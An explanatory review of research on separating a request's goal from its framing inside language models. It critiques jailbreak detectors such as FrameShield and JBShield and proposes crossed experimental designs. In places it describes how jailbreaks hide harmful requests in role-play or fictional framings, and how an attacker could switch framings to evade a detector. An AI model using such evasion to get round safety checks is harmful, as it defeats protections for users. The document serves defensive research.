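To learn the difference between a request's goal and its framing, a network needs examples in which one changes while the other stays the same. Four harmless prompts are enough to illustrate this design.

| Goal | As a scene in a play | As a letter to a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how to back up a computer | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
| Explain how to prune a rose | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |

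Prompts 1 and 2 share a goal, as do 3 and 4. Prompts 1 and 3 share a framing, as do 2 and 4.

Farzam and colleagues built a much larger set of this kind, *GoalFrameBench*. They took jailbreak prompts that PAIR had produced and harmless requests from a public safety benchmark. GPT-4.1 then wrote up to ten versions of each prompt with the same goal and a new framing, and up to ten with the same framing and a new goal. This gave 5,286 prompts, including the originals. Another 983 prompts contain a goal with no framing, for a total of 6,269. The researchers used these prompts to form 86,824 pairs that share a goal and 89,419 that share a framing.

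The training depends on knowing which prompts share a goal or a framing, although the researchers describe it as self-supervised. They have this information because they specified each prompt's goal and framing when they generated it. New prompts don't need labels after training.

The design relies on GPT-4.1 to change either the goal or the framing of a request while keeping the other fixed. But a new goal often requires changes to the framing, and a new framing can make the goal vaguer or milder. GPT-4.1 also refused some of the requests to write harmful prompts. The researchers retried each at most three times, so the set may under-represent the goals it refused most often. They did not release the full corpus with the paper, so others can't easily check how well the goals and framings were held constant.

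### An encoder with two heads

Farzam and colleagues trained a network called *ReDAct* on a language model's activations, without changing the language model. ReDAct passes an activation from one layer through two small networks, or heads. One head produces a goal representation $v_g$ and the other a framing representation $v_f$. A decoder is trained to rebuild the activation from both.

Like a sparse autoencoder, ReDAct has a reconstruction step, but it has no sparsity penalty and no dictionary of features to read. Unlike a function vector, its output doesn't come from attention heads, and adding it to the model would not make the model perform a task. ReDAct's own heads are nonlinear, so $v_g$ and $v_f$ are not simply projections onto fixed directions in activation space.

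Three losses shape the two representations. The *contrastive loss* makes the goal representations of two prompts similar if they share a goal, and dissimilar if they don't. Let $s^+$ be the dot product of $v_g$ for two prompts with the same goal, and let $s_j^-$ be its dot product with the $j$-th prompt that has a different goal. The loss for the pair is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j^-/\tau}},$$

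where the temperature $\tau$ is 0.1. Take the case of one matching prompt and one non-matching prompt. If their dot products are 0.9 and 0.7, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-2})\approx0.13$. If the values are the other way round, it is $\ln(1+e^{2})\approx2.13$. Because the matching prompt always has a different framing, the head can't recognise it by its framing and has to find something about the goal. The framing head learns in the same way from pairs that share a framing.

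The *orthogonality loss* is the average of $(v_g\cdot v_f)^2$, which penalises the two representations for pointing in similar directions. The *reconstruction loss* is the squared error of the rebuilt activation, which penalises the heads for discarding information. Farzam and colleagues gave the orthogonality loss half the weight of the other losses. They also tried an adversarial classifier, which trains each head to remove information about the other property.

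Training on one layer of Llama-3-8B took about four hours on a single H100 chip, or 128 hours for all 32 layers.

### Why some overlap remains

Farzam and colleagues allow some overlap between $v_g$ and $v_f$ because some goals and framings rarely occur together in fluent text. For example, people rarely phrase a request for a birthday poem as a bug report. The framing therefore gives some information about the goal, and a representation without this information would reconstruct the activation less accurately. They also think a detector may need information about how the goal and framing interact.

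These are good reasons not to demand that the two representations be statistically independent. However, the orthogonality loss measures only the angle between them. Suppose that some number $x$ describes the goal of a prompt, and that the heads produce

$$v_g=(x,0),\qquad v_f=(0,x).$$

A goal vector and a framing vector can have a dot product of zero for every prompt, and therefore zero orthogonality loss, while containing exactly the same information. A low orthogonality loss is therefore weak evidence of separation. The overlap can also reach zero when goals and framings depend on each other, although Farzam and colleagues argue that this dependence must keep it above zero.

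Several theorems support the method, but their conditions limit what they establish. One shows that the pairs preserve enough information to recover how often each goal and each framing occurs, as long as every goal and framing appears in a suitable pair. It does not show whether a network can find goals in activations.

Another theorem shows that, with unlimited data, a temperature approaching zero and a sufficiently flexible decoder, the best possible solution has a $v_g$ that identifies the goal completely and a $v_f$ that does the same for the framing. But Farzam and colleagues trained on a few thousand prompts at a temperature of 0.1, in batches of eight. Even under the theorem's conditions, $v_f$ may also contain information about the goal.

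The last result is that the overlap can't exceed the total loss divided by the weight on the orthogonality term. With a weight of 0.5, a total loss of 1 gives a bound of 2. If the representations have length 1, their squared dot product can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is informative only when the total loss is below 0.5.

### Measuring the separation

To test the result, Farzam and colleagues used *eta squared*, the share of the variation in a measurement that differences between groups account for:

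$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_k n_k(\bar v_k-\bar v)^2}{\sum_i(v_i-\bar v)^2}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the value for prompt $i$, $\bar v$ is the average over all prompts, and $\bar v_k$ is the average over the $n_k$ prompts in group $k$. A result of 0 means all the groups have the same average, and 1 means the group determines the value exactly.

Suppose one entry of $v_f$ is 1, 5, 3 and 7 for prompts 1 to 4 in the earlier grid. The overall average is 4, and the squared distances from it add up to $9+1+1+9=20$. The averages by framing are 2 for the plays and 6 for the letters, so the numerator is $2\times4+2\times4=16$ and $\eta^2=0.8$. The averages by goal are 3 and 5, which give a numerator of 4 and $\eta^2=0.2$, so this entry mostly reflects framing.

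The real separation is much weaker. The table gives $\eta^2$ for each representation, grouped by goal and by framing.

| Model | $v_g$ by goal | $v_g$ by framing | $v_f$ by framing | $v_f$ by goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
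| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B, main text | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B, appendix | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The goal representation is reasonably selective in most models, but the framing representation, which the detector uses, is not. In Llama-3-8B, the framing representation scores 0.22 for framing and 0.18 for goal. The gap between the two scores is 0.02 to 0.09 in the other models except Mistral-7B, for which the paper gives two different sets of figures. In the appendix's set, the framing representation reflects the goal slightly more than the framing.

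Even these gaps are hard to interpret, because $\eta^2$ tends to be too high when there are many groups. As *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* explains, it equals the $R^2$ of a regression with one fewer predictor than there are groups, and $R^2$ rises by chance as predictors are added. If 6,000 random numbers were split arbitrarily into 600 groups of ten, the expected $\eta^2$ would be $599/5999\approx0.10$. The bias is usually small when samples are large, according to *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, but here it depends on the number of prompts per group. If the corpus has more distinct framings than goals, chance alone would give framing the higher $\eta^2$. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends corrected measures, which would make the comparison fairer.

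Another complication makes ReDAct's separation look worse than it is. Each framing appears with only some of the goals, so the two sets of labels are related, and even a perfect framing representation would score above zero for goal. The scores for the original activations would be a useful baseline to show how much of the separation ReDAct adds.

Farzam and colleagues also trained a separate ReDAct on each layer and found that the scores for goal and framing peaked at different depths. They suggest that models process the two along distinct pathways. But training converged more slowly in earlier layers and had trouble converging in some layers of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, so a low score may reflect failed training rather than missing information in the layer. Because the researchers only read the activations, the scores also can't show that the model uses either representation.

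### Flagging an unusual framing

The detector, *FrameShield*, is fitted to harmless framings and flags prompts that depart from them. It takes $v_f$ for about 1,200 harmless prompts, subtracts their average, and rotates and rescales the result so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. A prompt's anomaly score is the sum of its squared coordinates, excluding the main ones, which together account for 80% of the original variation.

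Suppose the first two of three coordinates are the main ones. A prompt at $(0,0,3)$ scores 9. If harmless framings follow a normal distribution, 95% of them score below 3.84, so the detector flags this prompt. A prompt at $(4,0,1)$ scores 1 and passes, although its first coordinate is four standard deviations from the average. FrameShield therefore detects only departures in directions along which harmless framings hardly vary.

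One version of the detector uses the language model's last layer. The other version scores 125 harmless and 125 harmful prompts at each layer in the second half of the model, then chooses the layer where the two groups' average scores are furthest apart relative to the spread of the scores.

GoalFrameBench is designed to put the same framing around harmful and harmless goals. A detector that used only a perfect representation of framing would give both prompts the same score, so no threshold could separate them. To the extent that FrameShield separates them, it must be using information about the goal that remains in $v_f$, or differences in framing that GPT-4.1 introduced when it changed the goal. Farzam and colleagues accept the first possibility when they argue that some overlap between goal and framing helps detection. Good detection is therefore not evidence that the two have been well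 separated, and a cleaner framing representation might make the detector worse.

### Comparison with JBShield

Farzam and colleagues mainly compare their method with *JBShield*, a detector by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025). JBShield also relies on two properties of a prompt, but represents each as a single direction. Zhang and colleagues found a *toxic* direction by randomly pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones, subtracting their activations at the last token, and taking the main direction of the differences. They found a *jailbreak* direction in the same way, using jailbreaks and plainly worded harmful prompts. JBShield flags a new prompt only if it is active along both directions.

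The toxic direction corresponds roughly to a harmful goal, and the jailbreak direction to a manipulative framing. On Mistral-7B, the toxic direction decoded to words such as "caution" and "warning". For a role-play attack, the jailbreak direction decoded to "character" and "persona".

Unlike Farzam and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues also changed the activations. When JBShield detected a jailbreak, it added the toxic direction and subtracted the jailbreak direction, in amounts set by the average differences between the groups of prompts. The average success rate of nine attacks on five models fell from 61% to 2%. This is good evidence that the two directions affect whether a model refuses.

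The next table gives accuracy and F1 on GoalFrameBench. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of jailbreaks a detector catches and the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
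| Vicuna-13B | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.87 |

FrameShield with a chosen layer has higher accuracy than JBShield on all eight models, and much higher accuracy on several. On Llama-3-8B, though, accuracy rises by only 0.01 while F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.69. On Mistral-7B, both versions of FrameShield have higher accuracy but lower F1 than JBShield. Only these two models had convergence problems, which Farzam and colleagues think led to a poor choice of layer.

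Using the last layer of Llama-2-7B, the detector had an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.70. If half the test prompts were harmful, these scores would mean that it caught nearly every jailbreak but also flagged about 80% of the harmless prompts.

Farzam and colleagues also compared detectors on the original PAIR jailbreaks. On Mistral-7B, FrameShield scored 0.92 for accuracy and 0.64 for F1, while JBShield scored 0.88 for both. Such a gap between accuracy and F1 can arise when jailbreaks are rare in the test set. For example, if 100 of 1,000 prompts are jailbreaks, and a detector catches 71 of them but wrongly flags 51 harmless prompts, its accuracy is 0.92 and its F1 is 0.64. A detector that flagged nothing would still have an accuracy of 0.90.

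This comparison's JBShield figures for the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models appear to come from Zhang and colleagues' paper rather than a new test, because they match it to two decimal places. For Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B, the matching figures are for jailbreaks that users had shared online, not for PAIR. Using the PAIR figures could change which method scores higher. On Vicuna-13B, the comparison gives JBShield 0.79 and FrameShield 0.89, but Zhang and colleagues reported 0.98 for JBShield on PAIR prompts.

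Zhang and colleagues also seem to use "accuracy" to mean the share of jailbreaks detected. They report an accuracy of 0.00 for some detectors on tests where half the prompts were harmless. By the usual definition, a detector that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 0.50 on those tests. The GoalFrameBench results are therefore better evidence for FrameShield, even though FrameShield's developers made that benchmark.

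### New goals and harmless stories

A detector that used only framing should work equally well whatever the goal. To test this, Farzam and colleagues built the set of harmless reference prompts from some categories of goal, such as fraud or cybersecurity, and tested FrameShield on others. With a chosen layer, its accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.89 to 0.75 on Qwen3-4B and from 0.81 to 0.59 on Vicuna-13B. Accuracy rose on three other models, including Llama-3-8B (from 0.76 to 0.83), so the new categories were not simply harder.

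Farzam and colleagues consider most of the gaps small and conclude that FrameShield generalises well. But the large drops, two of them on the models where it had done best, suggest that FrameShield depends partly on the goal. Such drops are also likely if $v_f$ contains a lot of information about the goal. A more demanding test would use kinds of framing left out of training, since an attacker who learns that a detector recognises film scripts can switch to another framing.

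Many people, including novelists, teachers and safety researchers, have good reasons to use an unusual framing. To test whether JBShield flags harmless requests because of their framing, Zhang and colleagues took 850 role-play jailbreaks and replaced the harmful request in each with a harmless one. JBShield let through 91 to 97% of these prompts on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. On Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B it let through only 19%, because it detected the toxic concept in prompts that no longer had harmful content. On those two models, the supposedly toxic direction must be partly responding to the framing.

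FrameShield has no separate check for a harmful goal, so it depends on data that includes enough harmless framings of the same kind. GoalFrameBench contains harmless requests in jailbreak-style framings, and the false-alarm rate on those prompts alone would be more informative than a score for the whole set. Even if the detector works as intended, its threshold flags about 5% of harmless prompts. In 10,000 requests that included ten attacks, it would raise about 500 false alarms and catch at most ten attacks.

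## Could sparse features and function vectors separate goal from framing?

Farzam and colleagues trained a new network to separate goal from framing, but its framing representation still held a lot of information about the goal. Sparse features and function vectors offer another way to attempt the separation, because researchers can change them inside a model and see how the reply changes. Researchers have already used such tools to study how a user's stated purpose changes an answer, and whether a model represents harm separately from its tendency to refuse. A full test of the separation would vary goals and framings independently, then change each one inside the model. This test is still a proposal, although several experiments from 2026 have tried parts of it.

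### A stated purpose and a wrong answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer a simple multiple-choice question correctly but get it wrong when the user says they plan to use the answer for harm. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues investigated why in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (2025). The question stays the same, so the goal is fixed and only the stated purpose varies.

The experiment used 129 two-option questions, each paired with a statement of harmful intent. Accuracy was 100% without the statements and 48.1% with them. A model that always identified the right option and avoided it would score close to 0%, while guessing would score 50%. The result therefore looks more like guessing than consistently choosing the wrong answer.

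Features from a crosscoder helped locate the loss. One feature is normally active on the correct option. The harmful purpose weakened it, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one, so the model usually still represented which answer was right. The failure occurred at the next step, in certain attention heads that normally attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward. With the harmful purpose in the prompt, these heads gave the two options similar attention, and often slightly more to the wrong one. This rules out the idea that the heads select the correct option and a later layer reverses it.

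Features can affect both the queries and the keys that an attention head compares. Goel and colleagues found that a "refuse and redirect" feature on the query side lowers the attention score of tokens on which harm-detection features are active. The effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" feature.

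To see how this could produce a wrong answer, suppose the head's usual preference adds 3 to the correct option's score, and refusal combined with a harm feature subtracts 4. These numbers are made up, but the last column gives the accuracy in the real experiment.

| Situation | Score, correct option | Score, wrong option | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated purpose | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Harmful purpose | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 | 48.1% |
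| Refusal feature suppressed | 3 | 0 | 93% |
| Harm feature added to the wrong option | −1 | −4 | 81% |
| Harm feature suppressed on the correct option | 3 | 0 | Not consistently restored |

Suppressing the refusal feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads also restored accuracy to 93%. This is strong evidence that the feature acts through those heads, because the intervention does not change the feature's other effects.

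The simple account fails in the last row of the table. Harm detection may be spread over several features and layers, so that suppressing one feature isn't enough. Parts of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct also interacted with the refusal feature, in ways the team had not worked out. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

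The original base model scored 100% even with the harmful statements, so the behaviour appeared during post-training. The underlying mechanism may predate post-training, which may only have extended it to new cases.

For one narrow task, sparse features can distinguish a model's representation of the answer from the effect of the user's purpose. But Goel and colleagues compared a harmful purpose with no purpose. Adding harmless purposes, such as writing a safety course, would show whether any of these features respond to any stated purpose or only to harmful ones. Stated roles can have a similar effect. In an example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a prompt that leads the model to answer as a preschool child makes a feature for "I don't know" more active, although the model gives the right answer by default.

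### Harmfulness and refusal

If a model's only representation of harm were its tendency to refuse, any framing that prevented the refusal would also hide the harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. At each position, they located one cluster of harmful instructions that the model refused and another of harmless instructions that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was nearer to the exceptions, the harmful instructions the model accepted and the harmless ones it refused. The exceptions tended to fall nearer the cluster that matched their harmfulness at the end of the instruction, but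 nearer the cluster that matched the model's behaviour at the end of the prompt.

The researchers could not choose which instructions the model would refuse, so the harmful ones it accepted may have been milder than those it refused. That would have moved them towards the harmless cluster, so the result is more convincing because they were still closer to the harmful cluster at the end of the instruction.

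Zhao and colleagues also steered the models with a refusal direction and a *harmfulness direction*, which is the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters. Adding either one to a harmless instruction can make the model refuse. To tell their effects apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

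The first result is more informative, because a direction that merely promoted refusals should not make a model say "Certainly". An unchanged "No" is ambiguous because "No" is also a word of refusal. In reply to a reader's comment on their post about the paper, Zhao and colleagues said that the refusal direction may mainly elicit words of refusal. It might therefore push the model towards "No" regardless of what the model represents about harm.

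For some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was weak but the harmfulness signal remained strong. Zhao and colleagues used this to build a detector from the clusters at the end of the instruction. On persuasive prompts that had bypassed Qwen2's safeguards, the detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. Harmfulness can therefore remain detectable under at least some changes of framing.

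Later research has built on the distinction. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that vary how much computation each token gets, trained a probe for harmful intent on every layer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16, but later layers could still reverse the decision to refuse. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that recognising harm is more likely to lead to a refusal.

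However, harmfulness is only one property of a goal, and refusal is a property of the response. A harmfulness direction can't distinguish between harmless goals, such as pruning roses and backing up a computer. Zhao and colleagues also found that the direction varied between categories of risk, so even harmfulness may not correspond to a single direction. A direction that seems to track harm may also partly track framing, as JBShield's toxic direction did on two models.

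### Every goal in every framing

In Farzam and colleagues' data, each framing appears with only some of the goals. A cleaner design would put every goal in every framing, with the same number of prompts for each combination. Knowing a prompt's framing would then reveal nothing about its goal. The test proposed below uses that design, and its numbers are invented.

Four prompts can cover every combination of a harmless or harmful goal with a plain or fictional framing. In a two-by-two table of these prompts, each cell would give the activity of the same dictionary feature.

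| Goal | Plain | Fictional | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The squared distances of the four values from the overall average of 1.5 add up to

$$2.25+2.25+12.25+0.25=17.$$

The averages by goal are 1.5 below and 1.5 above the overall average, and each covers two prompts, so goal accounts for $4\times1.5^2=9$ of the 17. The averages by framing are 1 above and 1 below, so framing accounts for $4\times1^2=4$. The remaining 4 is the *interaction*, the part that depends on the combination of goal and framing. If the effects of goal and framing added up, the harmful plain prompt would score $1.5+1.5+1=4$, but it scores 5. Each of the four prompts differs from its predicted score by 1, which gives the interaction's $4\times1^2=4$.

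Goal therefore explains 9/17 of the variance (53%), framing 4/17 (24%) and their interaction 4/17 (24%). The feature responds to both goal and framing. A pure goal feature would have the same activity in both framings, such as 5 and 5 for the harmful goal.

It might still be a good detector, since any threshold between 0 and 1 separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. But a researcher who set the threshold at 2 after looking only at plain prompts would miss the harmful request in the story.

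An interaction like this can come from the autoencoder's ReLU rather than from the language model. If the effects of goal and framing added up, the harmless fictional prompt would score $1.5-1.5-1=-1$, but the feature can't go below zero. Suppose the encoder's raw readings for the direct and fictional prompts were 0 and −4 with the harmless goal, and 5 and 1 with the harmful one. Fiction lowers both readings by 4, so the raw readings contain no interaction. The ReLU creates one when it replaces −4 with 0. Researchers should therefore analyse the raw readings as well as the activities.

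A real test would need many more prompts, perhaps 1,000, covering 20 goals, 10 framings and five wordings of each combination. Chance inflates these shares, as it does $\eta^2$, so even random activity would give expected shares of 19/999 for goal (2%), 9/999 for framing (1%) and 171/999 for the interaction (17%). An uncorrected interaction share of 17% would therefore not be evidence of an interaction. Researchers would also have to choose features on one set of prompts and measure them on another, because some of the many thousands of features in a dictionary will match the labels by chance.

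*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) has come closest to this design with sparse features. The study used 60 medical cases, each written as a structured report or a conversational description. The model had to say how urgently the patient needed care, by choosing a letter or answering in free text. With conversational descriptions, allowing free text raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points in Gemma 3 4B and lowered it by 10.0 points in the 12B model.

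To see where the difference arose, the researchers kept the conversational description and varied the answer format. Medical features were active on the description in both formats but inactive at the token where the model chose a letter. At that token, features associated with the multiple-choice instructions accounted for most of the direct effect on the letters.

The multiple-choice instructions came after the medical description, and a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the instructions could not have changed the activations there. The agreement between formats on the description is therefore less informative than it sounds. The inactive medical features also had, by definition, no direct effect on the letter, although attention could have carried their information to that token in another form. If a test of goals and framings always put the framing last, the framing could not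 change the goal features in the earlier text, and those features would appear perfectly stable whatever the model did with them later.

### Changing one factor and keeping the other

A feature with high goal variance may still have no effect on the reply, so the next step in the proposed test is to change the feature and check both the goal and the framing of the reply. Suppose one prompt asks for an explanation of computer backups as a scene in a play, and another asks for an explanation of rose pruning in the same form. A researcher would run the first prompt with its goal features set to their values from the second. If those features carry only the goal, the reply should be a scene about rose pruning. If the researcher instead set the framing features to their values from a prompt that asks for a letter, the reply should be a letter about backups.

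Korznikov and colleagues used a two-sided check of this kind when they tested fact editing. The edit had to change Paris's country to Japan without changing its language. Hoang and colleagues used a similar check from the RAVEL benchmark.

Their results suggest that a few features may not be enough to represent a goal. An automated search for the smallest set of features that could change a city's country selected 12,900 from a ReLU dictionary of about 65,000, 2,828 from a TopK dictionary, and 3,654 from a Matryoshka dictionary. Those sets had to cover many cities and countries, but a goal such as "explain how to prune a rose" is no simpler an attribute than a country.

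The function-vector version would use averages instead of a dictionary. Let $a_j(g,f)$ be the output of attention head $j$ at the last token of a prompt with goal $g$ and framing $f$. Averaging over framings gives $\bar a_j^{\,g}$, which keeps what prompts with that goal share. Averaging over goals gives $\bar a_j^{\,f}$ for the framing. To change the goal from $g$ to $g'$, a researcher adds

$$\sum_{j\in\mathcal A}\left(\bar a_j^{\,g'}-\bar a_j^{\,g}\right)$$

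to the activations on a new prompt, where $\mathcal A$ is the set of chosen heads. Anything common to every prompt cancels in the subtraction. The same formula with $f$ and $f'$ changes the framing.

Suppose one head gives these outputs:

| Goal | Play | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Computer backups | (2, 1, 1) | (2, −1, −1) |
| Rose pruning | (−2, 1, −1) | (−2, −1, 1) |

The goal averages are $(2,0,0)$ for backups and $(-2,0,0)$ for roses. To change the backup play's goal to roses, we add the difference, $(-4,0,0)$, and get $(-2,1,1)$. The first two entries are right for a play about roses, but the third should be −1. That entry depends on the combination of goal and framing, so it cancels in every average, and no vector made from these averages can correct it.

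Each patch would need controls, such as a vector of the same length made from shuffled labels, and would need to be tested on new prompts whose wording wasn't used to compute the averages. It would be best to start with harmless goals, so that refusals don't complicate the test of the separation.

Opiełka and colleagues have tried much of this with concepts and question formats in place of goals and framings. The heads whose outputs grouped by concept were mostly not the ones that made the model perform the task, and the same could be true of heads whose outputs group by goal. No one has yet run this kind of experiment with stated roles, purposes or fictional scenes.

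### When goal and framing don't add up

Adding one vector shifts every activation by the same amount, so it can't change the distances between them. This may matter because prompts appear to rearrange activations as well as shift them. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts or pictures with two different instructions, for example to name a story's topic or its emotion. They fitted increasingly flexible transformations from the activations under the first instruction to those under the second, then inserted the transformed activations while the model processed new items under the first instruction.

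Suppose a topic instruction places four stories at $(\pm3,\pm1)$, where the first coordinate represents topic and the second represents emotion. Stories on the same topic are then 2 apart, and stories with the same emotion are 6 apart. An emotion instruction might place them at $(\pm1,\pm3)$ instead, which swaps these distances. Shrinking the topic axis and stretching the emotion axis can move each story to its new position, but no shift or rotation can, because both leave the distances between stories unchanged.

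In the real models, a shift made the output agree better with the second instruction, and so did adding a rotation with uniform scaling. An *affine* map, which can also stretch and mix dimensions, was the first to come close to reproducing the second instruction's arrangement. This suggests that a goal vector could change the reply while leaving the activations at the layer where it is added quite unlike those of a real prompt with the new goal. It doesn't rule out function vectors, since a shift at one layer may cause later layers to rearrange the activations.

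Sparse features can interact too. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes measuring this by keeping random subsets of a group of features, recording the model's behaviour each time, and fitting that behaviour as a sum of individual effects. $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is the share of variance that the sum does not explain. Suppose a behaviour has strength 1 when a "harmful goal" feature and a "fiction" feature are both present, and 0 otherwise. If each feature is kept independently with probability 1/2, the variance is 3/16. Individual effects explain 2/16 of it, so $\mathrm{SAR}_1=1/3$. Patching either feature alone would give a misleading account of that behaviour.

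A dictionary could also represent some interactions between features directly. *PolySAE* (2026) adds terms for combinations of features to the decoder, and its examples include prefixes and suffixes that combine with a word's meaning. It is unknown whether such terms would capture a goal in a particular framing.

Refusals provide direct evidence that a request and its wrapper interact. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of pairing a particular request with a particular wrapper was much more similar in models from the same pretraining run than in models from different runs. An interaction found in one model may therefore not hold in another, even if both were trained on the same data.

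### New framings and missing features

As with FrameShield, a demanding test would use kinds of framing that researchers had left out when choosing features or vectors. It would also need to vary how much of the request's original wording these framings keep. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses sparse features for defence, distinguishes attacks that wrap a request in other text from attacks that rewrite it. If the original request appears word for word inside a story, a feature can look stable across framings just by responding to the request's vocabulary.

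In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) wrote 653 messages about emotional difficulties in six versions each, with different framings. Writing a message as clinical documentation raised the odds that the models would read more into it than it said about sixfold. Linear probes trained on five versions predicted this tendency in the sixth with a balanced accuracy of 0.73 to 0.83. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt scored 0.89 to 0.94, but it may have been tested on framings it had seen in training, which is easier.

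These probes read the activation at the last token of the model's reply, so they could have detected the tendency from what the model had already written. This makes them weak evidence that the prompt's framing has a general representation. Subtracting a direction for the tendency reduced it in several models, but the reduction was sometimes smaller at higher subtraction strengths, and the test used only 50 prompts per model.

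The data also show that it is hard to keep the goal fixed while changing the framing. One message begins "I've been feeling emotionally unsettled lately", and its documentation version begins "Patient reports general emotional uncertainty". The first writer seems to want support, while the second could be a clinician who wants help with notes. Before using such pairs, researchers could ask people who don't know the purpose of the experiment whether the two versions have the same goal.

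Vocabulary can also mislead goal detectors. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that mistook talk of strategy in a game for harmful intent. A crossed design should therefore include harmless goals with alarming words and harmful goals without them. Otherwise, a feature for violent language could be mistaken for a feature for a harmful goal.

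A dictionary may also lack the relevant features. To check, researchers could calculate the goal and framing shares for the full activations, the autoencoder's reconstructions and the remaining error. If the error contained much of the variation due to framing, the absence of a framing feature would be stronger evidence about the dictionary than about the model. This is a concern because, in Smith and colleagues' study of harmful intent, using reconstructions hurt a probe mainly on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Head averages avoid this problem, but they can't be read as a list of concepts.

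### Scoring replies with no single right answer

Goel and colleagues could measure accuracy because each of their questions had one correct letter, but a scene about pruning roses has many acceptable versions. Without a correct answer, the average indirect effect isn't defined, so researchers can't use it to choose heads.

Adler and colleagues' method for ranking heads avoids this problem because it doesn't need a right answer. When they used different prompts for the same task, seven to ten of the top ten heads stayed the same. But a head might depart from the average because of the goal, the framing or some other feature of the prompt. In a crossed design, researchers could split each head's departures into the same three shares described for the feature above, then use patching to test the heads with the largest goal or framing shares.

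The grid also supplies a target for every patch. If a patch is meant to turn a play about backups into a play about roses, the reference can be the model's own reply to the real prompt for a play about roses. Researchers could measure how much the patch raises the probability of that whole reply, and compare this with the increase for the model's letter about roses. Looking only at the first token wouldn't work, because a play may open with a stage direction whatever its subject. But in a long reply, earlier words make later ones easier to predict, so part of the measured effect would come from those words rather than the patch. People or a separate language model could therefore also rate replies that the patched model writes freely, with one score for whether the reply carries out the new goal and another for whether it keeps the old framing.
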